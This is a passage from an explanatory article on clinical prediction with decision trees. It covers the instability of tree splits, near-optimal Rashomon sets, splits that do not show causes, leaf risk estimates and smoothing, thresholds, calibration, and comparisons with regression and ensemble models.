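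Their second study used a tree based on the Busselton records. Participants were given a goal (to understand a prediction, change it or keep it) and then chose follow-up questions. Whatever their goal, they most often chose to ask which changes would lead to a different prediction. As Mr Bender's case showed, a path alone may not answer this.

An answer to a follow-up question can describe the tree accurately but still be poor health advice. One of Maruf and colleagues' examples is a 45-year-old non-smoker whom the tree classifies as low risk. According to the explanation, changing any one of several factors, including alcohol intake, blood pressure and diabetes, would not change the prediction. This is true of the tree, but the reader could conclude that high blood pressure or diabetes would not harm their heart. Tests of whether people understand an explanation should therefore also check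 what they believe about the disease after reading it.

The explanations people prefer may also differ from those that help them understand. Xuan and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that compared several kinds of explanation for a decision tree. Answers to "why?" produced the best understanding, ahead of answers to "why not?", "how to?" and "what if?". People in Maruf and colleagues' study most often asked how to get a different prediction, which is closer to "how to?". Patients may need both kinds of answer, since knowing why a tree made a prediction and knowing what would change it help with different decisions.

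### Patients and clinicians

There is little direct evidence about how patients understand trees that predict their own risk. In the Busselton and diabetes experiments, members of the public read about someone else, and the Vancouver participants only imagined using a system. They all had a reason to study the explanations, because a researcher was about to ask about them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online study of decision support, found that many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. That study was not specifically about trees, but it suggests that a patient who can follow a tree when asked to might not do so at home.

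Clinicians should have less trouble with the vocabulary, but there are also few direct tests of how well they understand individual trees. The studies of the chest pain and ADHERE trees measured how well the trees predicted outcomes. A doctor who can follow a path through a tree may still not know where the tree is unreliable.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites a survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in late 2024, and says it remains unclear which types of explanation they value most. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compares how understandable and actionable explanations are when a model predicts whether a patient needs hospital admission. Such comparisons can help a hospital choose a format, but the self-driving car experiment shows that the format people prefer may not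 be the one they use most accurately.

Even a prediction that clinicians understand and use may not change what they do. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised experiment by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, clinicians read written descriptions of patients. Seeing a model's prediction made their estimates of prognosis more accurate, and absolute predictions helped more than comparisons with a reference alone. But the predictions did not change key decisions about referring patients to palliative care or planning their future care. The researchers suggest adding explanations in later experiments, which would show whether knowing the reasons for a prediction affects these decisions.

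## Whether the splits describe the disease or the sample

A reader can understand every split in a tree and still learn little about the disease if slightly different records would have produced different splits. A CART diagram doesn't show which splits reflect the disease and which reflect the particular patients in the training data. Neufeld and colleagues write that people without technical expertise find these trees easy to read, but warn that even a practitioner may not know whether they are interpreting signal or noise.

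### How two patients can change a tree

Consider again the 200 invented patients, 40 of whom had the event, and suppose their records include blood pressure as well as age.

| Group | Patients | Events | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, high blood pressure | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Over 60, normal blood pressure | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 60 or younger, high blood pressure | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 60 or younger, normal blood pressure | 100 | 9 | 9% |

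The age question has a gain of 0.030 and the blood pressure question has a gain of 0.025, so CART splits on age first. If we remove two patients who were over 60, had normal blood pressure and had the event, the gains among the other 198 are 0.026 for age and 0.029 for blood pressure, so CART splits on blood pressure first. The questions further down can then change as well.

If the software prunes by impurity, with a penalty of 0.004 per leaf, each tree keeps one more split. The first tree splits patients over 60 by blood pressure and leaves younger patients in a single leaf. The second splits patients with high blood pressure by age and leaves everyone else in a single leaf.

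| Group | Risk with age first | Risk with blood pressure first |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60, high blood pressure | 40% | 40% |
| Over 60, normal blood pressure | 20% | 9% |
| 60 or younger, high blood pressure | 10% | 15% |
| 60 or younger, normal blood pressure | 10% | 9% |

The trees predict nearly the same risk for 160 of the 200 patients, and they rank all 200 about equally well, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.70. For the other 40, they predict different risks using different splits. The first tree gives a 55-year-old with high blood pressure a 10% risk based on age alone. The second gives the same person a 15% risk, and high blood pressure is the first condition on the path.

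Two diagrams can also look different but contain the same rules. If both trees had kept all their splits, they would have formed the same four groups in a different order. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, allow for this by treating a tree as a collection of paths and finding the best match between the paths of two trees. When all the features are numerical, the distance between paths p and q is

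d(p, q) = Σ_j (|u_j^p − u_j^q| + |l_j^p − l_j^q|) / (2(u_j − l_j)) + λ·1(different class)

Here u_j^p and l_j^p are the highest and lowest values of feature j that path p allows, and u_j and l_j are the limits of that feature. The penalty λ applies only if the paths predict different classes. Suppose ages run from 20 to 100 and systolic pressures from 80 to 200. If the class stays the same, changing "age over 60" to "age over 65" gives a distance of 0.03, while replacing "age over 60" with "pressure over 140" gives 0.5.

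Bertsimas and Digalakis used this measure to choose more stable trees for six medical problems, including thrombosis and breast cancer. On average, stability improved by 38% and predictive power fell by 4.6%. They were concerned that a hospital retraining its model on new records might get a notably different tree, which could put doctors off using it. Choosing a stable tree makes this less likely, but a stable split can still be misleading about the disease.

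### Stable accuracy and stable structure

A tree's performance can hold up in new patients even if its splits are partly accidental. In *A decision tree to assess short-term mortality after an emergency department visit*, Esteban, Arostegui and colleagues (2015) used CART to predict death within 30 days among people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, who came to 16 Spanish hospitals when their symptoms worsened. They grew the tree on 1,252 patients, of whom 46 died, and tested it on 1,235 others. The splits use the patient's usual breathlessness, heart disease, age, level of consciousness, and laboured breathing, meaning visible use of extra muscles or abnormal chest movement. They then grouped the leaves into four risk classes.

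| Risk class | Deaths in the training half | Deaths in the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 of 792 (0.9%) | 10 of 779 (1.3%) |
| Medium | 9 of 227 (4.0%) | 7 of 250 (2.8%) |
| High | 13 of 159 (8.2%) | 10 of 145 (6.9%) |
| Very high | 17 of 74 (23.0%) | 15 of 61 (24.6%) |

The classes kept their order in the test half, and the tree's AUC fell only from 0.835 to 0.794. Esteban and colleagues also drew 2,000 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the original patients in which the same person can appear more than once. They called the results "very stable", even though fewer than 4% of the patients had died. However, they describe using these samples to calculate a median and a 95% range for the mortality estimates, which tests how stable the estimates are but not how often CART would choose the same splits.

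The splits seem to have varied between models. Some of the researchers' CART models used heart rate, but the researchers preferred laboured breathing because its data were more reliable. The two are related. Among patients without heart disease, heart rate averaged 102 in those with laboured breathing and 93 in the rest. A tree that used heart rate might have predicted nearly as well, but it would have given doctors a different description of the patients who die.

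Some of the tree's detail also depends on very few people. The highest-risk leaf, with 55% mortality, holds patients with extreme breathlessness, laboured breathing and a reduced level of consciousness. Only 39 of the 1,252 training patients had reduced consciousness, and seven of them died, so that leaf can contain at most seven deaths. The researchers justify their sample size by a rule of thumb of ten events (here, deaths) per predictor, as they had 46 deaths and five predictors. But they chose those five after comparing survivors with non-survivors on 15 characteristics, and 46 deaths is only about three per characteristic.

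A model's overall accuracy can also stay steady while its predictions for individual patients change greatly. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Pate and colleagues used logistic regression to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 500 patients, 35 of whom died. They then repeated the whole modelling process on bootstrap samples. The AUC varied little, with 95% of the values between 0.77 and 0.82, but a patient with a predicted risk of 20% in the original model had risks from about 0 to 80% in the repeated models. With 40,830 patients and 2,851 deaths, the range for such a patient was only 15% to 25%. Riley and colleagues did not test trees in this experiment, but they argue that the problem affects every modelling method. The COPD study had only slightly more deaths than their small sample, so its steady AUC is weak evidence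 that the tree or an individual patient's predicted risk would stay the same in a new sample.

Some published trees use even fewer events. Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, found one report that used only decision trees. It covered 537 patients in a neurological intensive care unit, 21 of whom developed an infection. Its two trees had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.92 on the records used to grow them, and nobody tested them on other patients. Only five infections fell in the high-risk group. Zhang and colleagues judge 21 events far too few to give stable estimates at the leaves of a tree with several levels.

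A separate report used logistic regression on the same 537 patients. It kept four predictors, while the tree report listed nine, and only age, serum albumin and seizures on admission appeared in both. The tree report also listed admission in summer, but 21 cases are too few to establish that infections are more common then, though they might be. The CART tree's first split was on how long the catheter had been in place, although the tree was meant for use at admission, when nobody knows this.

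### Many trees that predict about equally well

Trees are unstable partly because many different ones can fit the same records almost equally well, so a small change in the data can make a different tree the best. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed a method for finding every tree that performs almost as well as the best one. It scores trees in the same way as GOSDT, with a price λ for each leaf. The set of near-optimal trees is

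R(ε) = {t : Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*)}

where t* is the best tree, Obj is the score (lower is better), and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the best tree misclassifies 30% of 200 patients and has four leaves, at a price of 0.01 each. Its score is 0.34. With a tolerance of 5%, the set includes every tree that scores 0.357 or less, so another four-leaf tree qualifies if it makes no more than three extra mistakes.

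Xin and colleagues found about a trillion trees in one such set, for the COMPAS criminal justice records with λ at 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%. That tolerance is wide, and many of the trees may differ only in minor details or in the order of their splits. None of the study's datasets was clinical, so the size of the set for a typical hospital tree is unknown.

Growing trees on random subsets of the data misses most of the near-optimal trees. On the small Monk 2 dataset, the method of Xin and colleagues found about 100 million near-optimal trees. Several existing approaches, including CART on many subsets of the data, each found around 20,000 distinct trees, most of which were not near-optimal. Even if a developer repeats CART on bootstrap samples and keeps getting similar trees, there could still be many good trees that CART never builds.

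Xin and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain why accuracy can be stable when structure is not. If a developer removes K of n records, the new best tree was already in the original near-optimal set, provided that

ε ≥ 2K / (n × Obj(t*))

In the example with a score of 0.34, removing any two of the 200 patients gives 4 / 68, or about 0.06, so the new best tree was already within about 6% of the best score before the removal. When the researchers removed 1% of the records from a survey about restaurant coupons, good trees generally remained good, although the best tree could change. The theorem is about the best possible trees and doesn't guarantee the same for trees found by CART's greedy search.

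Because so many trees predict well, it is harder to claim that any one of them gives *the* explanation of a patient's risk. The path in the chosen tree still describes that tree's calculation exactly, which is the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind. But another tree with almost the same accuracy might reach the same prediction through different questions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that near-optimal models often disagree about which features matter, and that a change that reverses one model's prediction often fails to reverse another's. A patient who asks how to lower their predicted risk could therefore get advice that depends on an arbitrary choice between trees.

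One remedy is to report what the near-optimal trees have in common. Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's importance in every near-optimal tree and reported the lowest and highest values. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people visited bars was the most important feature in all of these trees. In the COMPAS records, the number of previous offences was very important in some of the trees, but the results did not show that any one feature dominated in all of them. A doctor would learn much more about a risk factor from a range like this than from its position in one tree.

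Doctors could also choose a tree from the set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster method that recovers nearly all of the near-optimal trees. A developer can then search them for trees that use particular features or agree with a causal hypothesis. This could prevent a strange rule from reaching patients, with little loss of accuracy. But if doctors choose a tree because it agrees with what they already believe, that agreement is no longer independent evidence for their beliefs.

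### Why a split is not a cause

Even a split that appears in every good tree may not represent a cause. In the invented records, the risk is 35% for people over 60 and 10% for younger people, a difference of 25 percentage points. But 75% of the older group have high blood pressure, compared with 17% of the younger group. The difference in risk between the age groups is 25 points among people with high blood pressure and 11 points among those with normal blood pressure. The average of these two differences, weighted by the number of patients at each blood pressure level, is about 17 points. This is closer to the effect of age alone, although other differences between the groups could still distort it.

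Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, criticises trees for not assessing net effects, meaning how risk changes with one factor when the others stay the same. A regression equation estimates these effects for the factors it includes. A split compares everyone on one side with everyone on the other, so the difference in risk also reflects the other ways the groups differ. Regression does not prove causation either, but it tries to separate the measured factors.

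CART can also leave out a predictor that is strongly linked to the outcome if it has already split on a related one, because the second predictor may then add little. In the ADHERE tree, for example, blood urea nitrogen and creatinine both reflect kidney function, so the first split, on urea nitrogen, may have captured most of the information in creatinine. Creatinine's absence from most paths is therefore not evidence that it is unrelated to risk in those patients.

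Marshall's main objection is that each split confines later questions to one part of the population. One of his examples is a tree that predicts which children with asthma will need hospital care. It first separates children who have been in hospital during the past six months from those who have not. Among those who have not, children who were prescribed asthma drugs by at least six doctors and made at least nine urgent clinic visits reach a high-risk leaf. The tree does not use this combination for the other children. A reader might conclude that it matters only for children who have not recently been in hospital, when it might matter just as much for the others.

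In a tree for tooth decay, being older than 6.7 years contributes to a high-risk label in some combinations, and being younger does in others. Marshall argues that such reversals may be real or may be a by-product of repeated splitting, with no way to test which. Later methods can test individual splits while correcting for CART's search. Still, a statistically convincing split may have no biological meaning, and Marshall warns that doctors may assume a tree's groups are biologically meaningful.

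One rule in the six-leaf heart disease tree in Sivaprasad and colleagues looks doubtful in the same way, since it gives high HDL cholesterol as a reason for high risk. Doctors usually associate higher HDL with lower risk of heart disease, and the researchers' "high" category begins at just 1. The pattern could be due to chance or to alcohol, which tends to raise HDL. The rule applies to people with a healthy BMI, and their branch doesn't split on drinking, so high HDL might partly identify heavier drinkers. The tree alone can't show which explanation is right, and a patient who took the rule as health advice might try to lower their HDL.

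Marshall instead proposes deciding in advance whether each factor should raise or lower risk, then searching only for high-risk rules in which every condition points in the expected direction. With HDL marked as protective, that search could never produce the rule about high HDL. This restriction would make rules easier to believe, but it would also hide any real pattern that contradicts current medical opinion. It also could not correct for unrecorded factors.

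A tree cannot split on factors that were not recorded. The 11 features in the heart disease experiment did not include family history or medication. Someone whose parents both had early heart attacks would follow the same path as an otherwise similar person with no such history, and might conclude that family history makes no difference. Missing treatment data can also distort the splits that do appear, since a drug may have lowered a patient's cholesterol to normal without removing the rest of their risk. In the COPD study, doctors measured two blood markers of heart strain or damage only when they saw fit, so Esteban and colleagues could not assess either marker. They cite other research in which mortality was 15 times higher when both were raised.

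A tree can still help in a causal study if the study's design provides the causal evidence. Lee and colleagues studied hospitals with superior nursing by comparing 23,715 pairs of surgical patients. Both patients in a pair had the same type of operation, but only one was treated at such a hospital. To group the pairs, the researchers gave CART data on whether exactly one patient in each pair had died, but not on which hospital that patient had attended. They then compared the hospitals within each group. They acknowledge that slightly different data would have produced a different tree and different groups to test. The splits only identify groups in which to compare the hospitals, so the conclusions about the hospitals depend on the matching and on how much bias from unmeasured differences could remain.

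### Catching a bad rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a 1990s project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death from pneumonia. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers found the asthma pattern through a separate system that learned readable rules from the same data.

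Doctors recognised that the pattern came from treatment, because hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided not to use it because they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

This is a strong reply to the criticism that trees can mislead. The pattern was in the data, so an unreadable model could learn it too, and doctors had a chance to object to the rule because they could read it. But this check works only for rules that look suspicious, and doctors would be much less likely to question a false rule that matched their expectations. Even an odd rule, such as the one about high HDL, can go unchallenged if an explanation lists it as an ordinary reason for high risk.

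Readers can also object only to features that appear in the tree. If the pneumonia data had included breathing medication, a tree might have split on that instead of asthma, and the reason for the low risk would have been harder to recognise. Readability therefore works best as a safeguard when someone who knows how patients were treated reviews the whole tree and the developer checks the data behind any surprising split.

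### A COVID-19 tree in other hospitals

A tree can be short, medically plausible and accurate where it was developed, and still work poorly elsewhere. In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a tree that needs only three blood measurements, using the records of 375 patients in Wuhan, 174 of whom died. The tree predicts death if lactate dehydrogenase, a marker of tissue damage, is at least 365 units per litre. Otherwise, it predicts survival if C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is below 41.2 mg/L. For the remaining patients, it predicts survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, and death if they do not. Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy of more than 90% and proposed the tree as a simple way to decide which patients to treat first.

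All three measurements are plausible signs of severe illness, and a doctor could memorise the tree. But the researchers had trained it on each patient's last available blood sample, which could have been taken shortly before death in those who died. A doctor setting priorities at admission has only the first sample. The catheter tree had a similar fault, because its first split used information from later in the patient's stay.

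The training data also had a high death rate, 46%, and a rule's predictions of death are less likely to be correct where fewer patients die. Suppose a rule correctly identifies 90% of the patients who will die and 90% of those who will survive. About 88% of its predictions of death are correct if 46% of patients die, but only 50% are correct if 10% die.

In 2021, Barish, Bolourani and colleagues tested the tree on patients in New York and found that it had limited clinical use (*External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model for patients with COVID-19*). Dupuis, De Montmollin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year about intensive care patients in *Limited applicability of a COVID-19 specific mortality prediction rule to the intensive care setting*. The tree's simplicity made it easy for other hospitals to copy and test,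 but a doctor who saw only its three questions could not have known when the original blood samples were taken.

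## What the risk shown in a leaf means

The COVID-19 tree predicted only a class, death or survival. Many tree diagrams show more than this, and readers can easily mistake one number for another. For the invented group of patients over 60, a diagram could show four things:

| Item | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | "Low risk" | Whether the leaf risk is above or below a threshold |
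| Leaf risk | 35% | The share of training patients in the leaf who had the event |
| Number of patients | 80 | How much evidence the leaf risk rests on |
| Accuracy | 80% | How often the predicted class is right across the whole tree |

Showing only the predicted class leaves out the most information. At the usual threshold of 50%, the leaf for patients over 60, in which 28 of 80 had the event, gets the same "low risk" label as the leaf for younger patients. A patient over 60 who sees only the label cannot know that about one in three people in their group had the event.

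A high-risk label can cover a mixed group too. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes a decision tree for heart disease that first separates the 44% of training patients with an abnormal thallium stress test, a scan of blood flow to the heart. Of these patients, 74% had heart disease. If the tree stopped there, a doctor who relied on the predicted class would also diagnose heart disease in the 26% who did not have it.

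### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose a missed case costs m, a false alarm costs f, and the leaf risk is p. Labelling the leaf "low risk" then costs an average of p × m per patient, and labelling it "high risk" costs (1 − p) × f. The high-risk label is cheaper when

p > f / (f + m)

The San Diego heart attack study used weights of 8 to 3, which set the threshold at 3/11, or 27%. This is why the weights changed the label on the over-60s leaf.

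Doctors often act at risks well below 50%. *Risk functions for prediction of cardiovascular disease in elderly Australians* (2003) describes guidance under which some people merited treatment once their five-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeded 10–15%. By the formula above, a threshold in that range implies that a missed case is about six to nine times as bad as a false alarm. A tree with a 50% threshold could label someone "low risk" when their risk is three times the level that would justify treatment. If the diagram shows the risk in each leaf, a doctor and patient can apply their own threshold.

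### Accuracy when few people have the outcome

The invented tree is 80% accurate overall, but its "low risk" label is right for 90% of the younger patients, who are in one leaf, and 65% of the older patients, who are in the other. Sivaprasad and Reiter make a similar point about their Busselton tree. Its accuracy of 0.92 is a single figure for the whole tree, so it does not distinguish a person in the leaf of 1,519 records from a person in the leaf of 19.

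That 0.92 is also barely above what a rule that called everyone low risk would probably score, because Maruf and colleagues report that 90% of their 2,874 records from the same survey were low risk. If the 456 test records had the same mix, about 46 of those people developed heart disease, and the tree's 36 or so mistakes could have been of very different kinds:

| Possible result on 456 people | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy | "Low risk" labels that are wrong |
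|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labelled low risk | 0 | 46 | 0 | 0.90 | 10.1% |
| Tree A | 10 | 36 | 0 | 0.92 | 8.1% |
| Tree B | 36 | 10 | 26 | 0.92 | 2.5% |

Trees A and B are equally accurate, but A misses more than three-quarters of the cases. A false alarm may lead to worry and further tests, whereas a missed case may lead someone to put off seeing a doctor. Sivaprasad and Reiter therefore consider measures of missed cases more important than accuracy, although patients may find them harder to interpret. One such measure is the false omission rate, the share of people labelled "low risk" who go on to have the outcome (the last column of the table). Within a single low-risk leaf, the false omission rate equals the leaf risk, so a diagram that shows the leaf risk already gives patients this rate.

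Sivaprasad and colleagues' 19-leaf Busselton tree does worse by this comparison, with 85% accuracy on test records. If about 90% of those records were also low risk, the tree made more mistakes than a rule that calls every record low risk. Low accuracy is not always a fault, because a tree that finds more of the cases will often raise more false alarms and so lose accuracy. Maruf and colleagues trained their tree to account for the imbalance by weighting the two kinds of error differently, and it was 82% accurate.

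### How uncertain a leaf risk is

If 28 of 80 past patients had the event, the true risk in similar patients could be somewhat above or below 35%. A Wilson interval gives a range of risks that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a share p of n patients, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for the over-60s leaf runs from about 25% to 46%, and for the younger group, with 12 events among 120 patients, it runs from 6% to 17%. The older patients are clearly at higher risk, but their interval includes the 27% threshold, so even the leaf's label is uncertain with the San Diego weights.

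Smaller leaves have much wider intervals. The highest-risk leaf in the Spanish COPD tree had 55% mortality and at most seven deaths, so it must have held 11 patients, six of whom died. Its interval runs from 28% to 79%. Even if nobody in the Busselton leaf of 19 records had developed heart disease, the interval would reach 17%, well above the average risk in the survey.

These intervals are too optimistic when they are calculated from training counts, because CART used those outcomes to choose the group and the formula does not account for this. The chi-square test has the same problem.

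The interval also describes the average risk in the leaf, which may not be any one patient's risk. In the invented records, 35% is the correct average for the over-60s leaf, but it is too low for patients in the leaf with high blood pressure (40%) and much too high for those with normal blood pressure (20%).

### Why small leaves look too certain

Leaf risks calculated from the training data tend to be too close to 0% or 100%. *Improved Class Probability Estimates from Decision Tree Models* (Margineantu and Dietterich, 2002) explains that this happens because the same data determine both the splits and the risks. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 20%, whatever their features. A group of ten patients has an 11% chance of containing no events. If CART can choose among ten separate groups of ten, the chance that at least one has no events is 68%. CART would favour a split that isolated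 such a group, and the leaf would show a risk of 0%. With ten groups of 50, the chance that at least one has no events is about 1 in 7,000.

A common remedy is to smooth the leaf risk, which means moving it towards a less extreme value. Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, consider a leaf with five training patients who all had the same outcome. The raw share is 100%, a bold claim to make from five people. The Laplace correction replaces k/N, the share of the leaf's N patients who had the outcome, with

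(k + 1) / (N + C)

where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary patient with the outcome and one without. The small leaf's risk falls to 6/7, or 86%, while the over-60s leaf barely changes, from 35% to 29/82, or 35.4%. Provost and Domingos found that the correction consistently improved how well trees ranked cases. Part of the reason may be that it breaks ties between leaves with very different amounts of evidence. Without it, 5 out of 5 and 100 out of 100 both give 100%.

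The correction works less well for rare outcomes, because it pulls every leaf towards 50%. Suppose a heart failure tree had a leaf of 20 patients, none of whom died. The corrected risk would be 1/22, or 4.5%, which is higher than the 4.2% average in the ADHERE registry, so a leaf without deaths would appear to carry above-average risk. An m-estimate avoids this by pulling towards the overall risk b instead:

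(k + m × b) / (N + m)

Here m sets how strong the pull is. With m at 20 and b at 4.2%, the same leaf gets a risk of 2.1%.

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) recommend m-estimates for trees, along with a method they call curtailment. When a patient's path leads to a very small group, curtailment uses the risk in the larger group above it. *RCProb* (2026) still describes Laplace correction and m-estimates as the usual remedies.

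Smoothing makes a leaf slightly harder to explain. An unsmoothed risk can be given as a count of real people, such as "28 of 80 patients like you", but a smoothed risk of 86% shown beside "5 of 5 patients" needs another sentence to explain the difference. With curtailment, the explanation should also leave out the last conditions on the path, because they were not used to calculate the risk.

The other remedy is to calculate the risks from patients held out of tree building. The developer keeps the splits, sends the held-out patients down the tree, and counts the outcomes in each leaf. The later ADHERE records provide such a check. The range of leaf risks narrowed from 2.1–21.9% to 2.3–19.8%, as expected if outcome rates in the training data are too extreme. The change was small because the registry had so many training stays for just five leaves.

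In a small dataset, few held-out patients may reach each leaf, which makes the risk estimates less precise. If only 40 held-out patients reached the over-60s leaf and 14 had the event, the interval would widen to 22–50%. Margineantu and Dietterich tried a related approach in an ensemble, estimating each tree's probabilities from the records left out of its random sample. It did not work well, perhaps because each tree had too few of these records.

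### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, 20% should have the event. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, call this a fairly weak requirement. In a population where 4.2% of heart failure patients die, a model could meet it by giving every patient a risk of 4.2%. If two equally common leaves both show 25%, their true risks could be 10% and 40%, and the model would still be calibrated because the definition pools patients with the same prediction.

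A useful model also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to patients who will have the event than to those who won't. The AUC measures this ranking but not whether the predicted risks are the right size. Halving every risk in a well-calibrated tree would leave its AUC unchanged, but the tree would then predict only half the risk that patients actually face.

Shaker and Hüllermeier show how tree size affects both properties, using a small artificial dataset with known true probabilities. They use the expected Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, summed over both classes. The score has three parts. Calibration loss measures the gap between a group's predicted risk and its true average risk. Grouping loss measures how much the true risks vary within a group. The third part is randomness that no model could predict.

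| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding. The single split produced leaf risks of 80% and 20%, when the true averages were 75% and 25%. Further splitting produced only leaf risks of 0% and 100%, and the total loss was worse than with no splits.

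Limiting a tree's size can make its risks more accurate and the tree easier to read when records are few, but accuracy and readability conflict when records are plentiful. Provost and Domingos generated 100,000 artificial records in which the true probability changed smoothly with one measurement. A tree pruned for accuracy made a single split and so gave only two probabilities. An unpruned tree with Laplace correction followed the true curve closely, but it needed many more leaves, which would make the whole tree much harder for a patient to read.

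### Two patients on either side of a cut-off

In the invented tree, a patient's risk jumps from 10% at age 60 to 35% at 61. A patient's true risk is unlikely to change that much in a year. The ADHERE tree has a similar jump, from 12.4% to 21.9%, at its creatinine cut-off. Repeating the blood test could easily move a patient near that cut-off from one leaf to the other.

Within a leaf, however, patients who differ widely get the same risk. Margineantu and Dietterich imagine a leaf for patients with a blood pressure above 160, where 90 of 100 have heart disease. Someone at 161 and someone at 250 both get a risk of 90%, although the second is surely at higher risk. A patient who compares their result with a relative's could therefore read too much into a small difference or miss a large one.

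Turning measurements into categories before growing the tree adds to the problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues did this to make their trees easier to read, labelling total cholesterol "high" above 5 and "normal" otherwise. Mohammed, Rudge and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of this in *Which Is More Useful in Predicting Hospital Mortality*, using 10,050 emergency admissions to an English hospital, 7% of which ended in death. They grew one tree from seven blood tests marked only as normal or abnormal, and another from the actual values.

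| | Normal or abnormal | Actual values |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| Average predicted risk in patients who died | 18.1% | 22.2% |
| Risk in the highest-risk leaf | 32.2% (572 patients) | 58.1% (86 patients) |

The AUC fell only a little, but the simpler tree could not pick out the small group in which more than half of the patients died. The AUC fell by a similar amount in 76,964 admissions elsewhere. Categories can also hide people who are slightly above average on many measurements. In *Multivariate risk estimation for coronary heart disease*, a study of the Busselton survey, Knuiman (1998) warns that counting a person's "at risk" values misses some people at high risk.

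Other models can also have jumps in predicted risk. In their review of models for catheter infections, Zhang and colleagues found that 16 of 18 models used continuous measurements that had been divided into categories, and most of the reports used logistic regression. But a regression can use the actual values, whereas a tree always has cut-offs. When a patient's value is close to a cut-off, a developer could at least show the risk in the neighbouring leaf.

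### Comparisons with other clinical models

Researchers can see the disadvantage of these jumps when they compare single trees with other models on the same patients. In *Regression trees for predicting mortality in patients with cardiovascular disease*, Austin, Lee and colleagues (2012) predicted death within 30 days of admission to Ontario hospitals. They built models on patients admitted in 1999–2001 and tested them on patients from 2004–2005. Across both periods, the study included 16,230 people with heart attacks and 15,848 with heart failure.

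The table shows their test results. Bagging and boosting, like random forests, combine many trees. Splines let a regression's predicted risk follow a curve as a measurement rises. The calibration slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| Model | Heart attack AUC | Heart attack slope | Heart failure AUC | Heart failure slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.767 | 0.896 | 0.661 | 0.890 |
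| Bagged trees | 0.820 | 1.174 | 0.725 | 1.215 |
| Random forest | 0.843 | 1.022 | 0.764 | 0.950 |
| Boosted trees, depth four | 0.852 | 1.040 | 0.777 | 1.108 |
| Logistic regression | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 1.032 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.858 | 0.985 | 0.786 | 0.985 |

The single tree ranked patients worst in both groups, and its predicted risks were somewhat too extreme. Bagged trees had the opposite problem. Their risks were not spread out enough, and their calibration slopes were further from 1 than the single tree's.

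The heart attack tree had eight leaves, so it could predict only eight risks, from 4.0% to 54.6%. Logistic regression predicted risks from 0.1% to 96.4% for the same patients. Austin and colleagues also varied one measurement at a time for an otherwise typical patient. In the tree, risk rose with age in a single step and did not change with blood pressure, heart rate, glucose or creatinine.

These results weaken the case for giving up accuracy to gain interpretability. Rudin counts logistic regression as interpretable, and here it did at least as well as the ensembles. A hospital that used the single tree instead would gain a flow chart that needs no arithmetic.

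More recent comparisons also favour other models over single trees. In *Machine learning to predict no reflow and in-hospital mortality*, a 2022 study of patients treated for a heart attack, a decision tree had an AUC of 0.79 for death in hospital, compared with 0.93 for a random forest. For "no reflow", when blood fails to return properly to the heart muscle after doctors reopen the artery, the tree had an AUC of 0.64 and the forest 0.79. The intervals around these figures were wide, and the tree did slightly better than a neural network at predicting death.

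Some newer studies do not test single decision trees. One example is *Machine learning-based prediction of one-year mortality after alloHCT*, a January 2026 paper on transplants of blood-forming cells from a donor. It reported a median AUC of 0.773 for a random forest and 0.742 for logistic regression.

Calibration is harder to compare, because many studies don't report it. Zhang and colleagues found that 4 of the 13 reports they reviewed did not assess it at all. A hospital that plans to show patients a percentage needs to know a model's calibration even more than its AUC.

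### When a tree does as well

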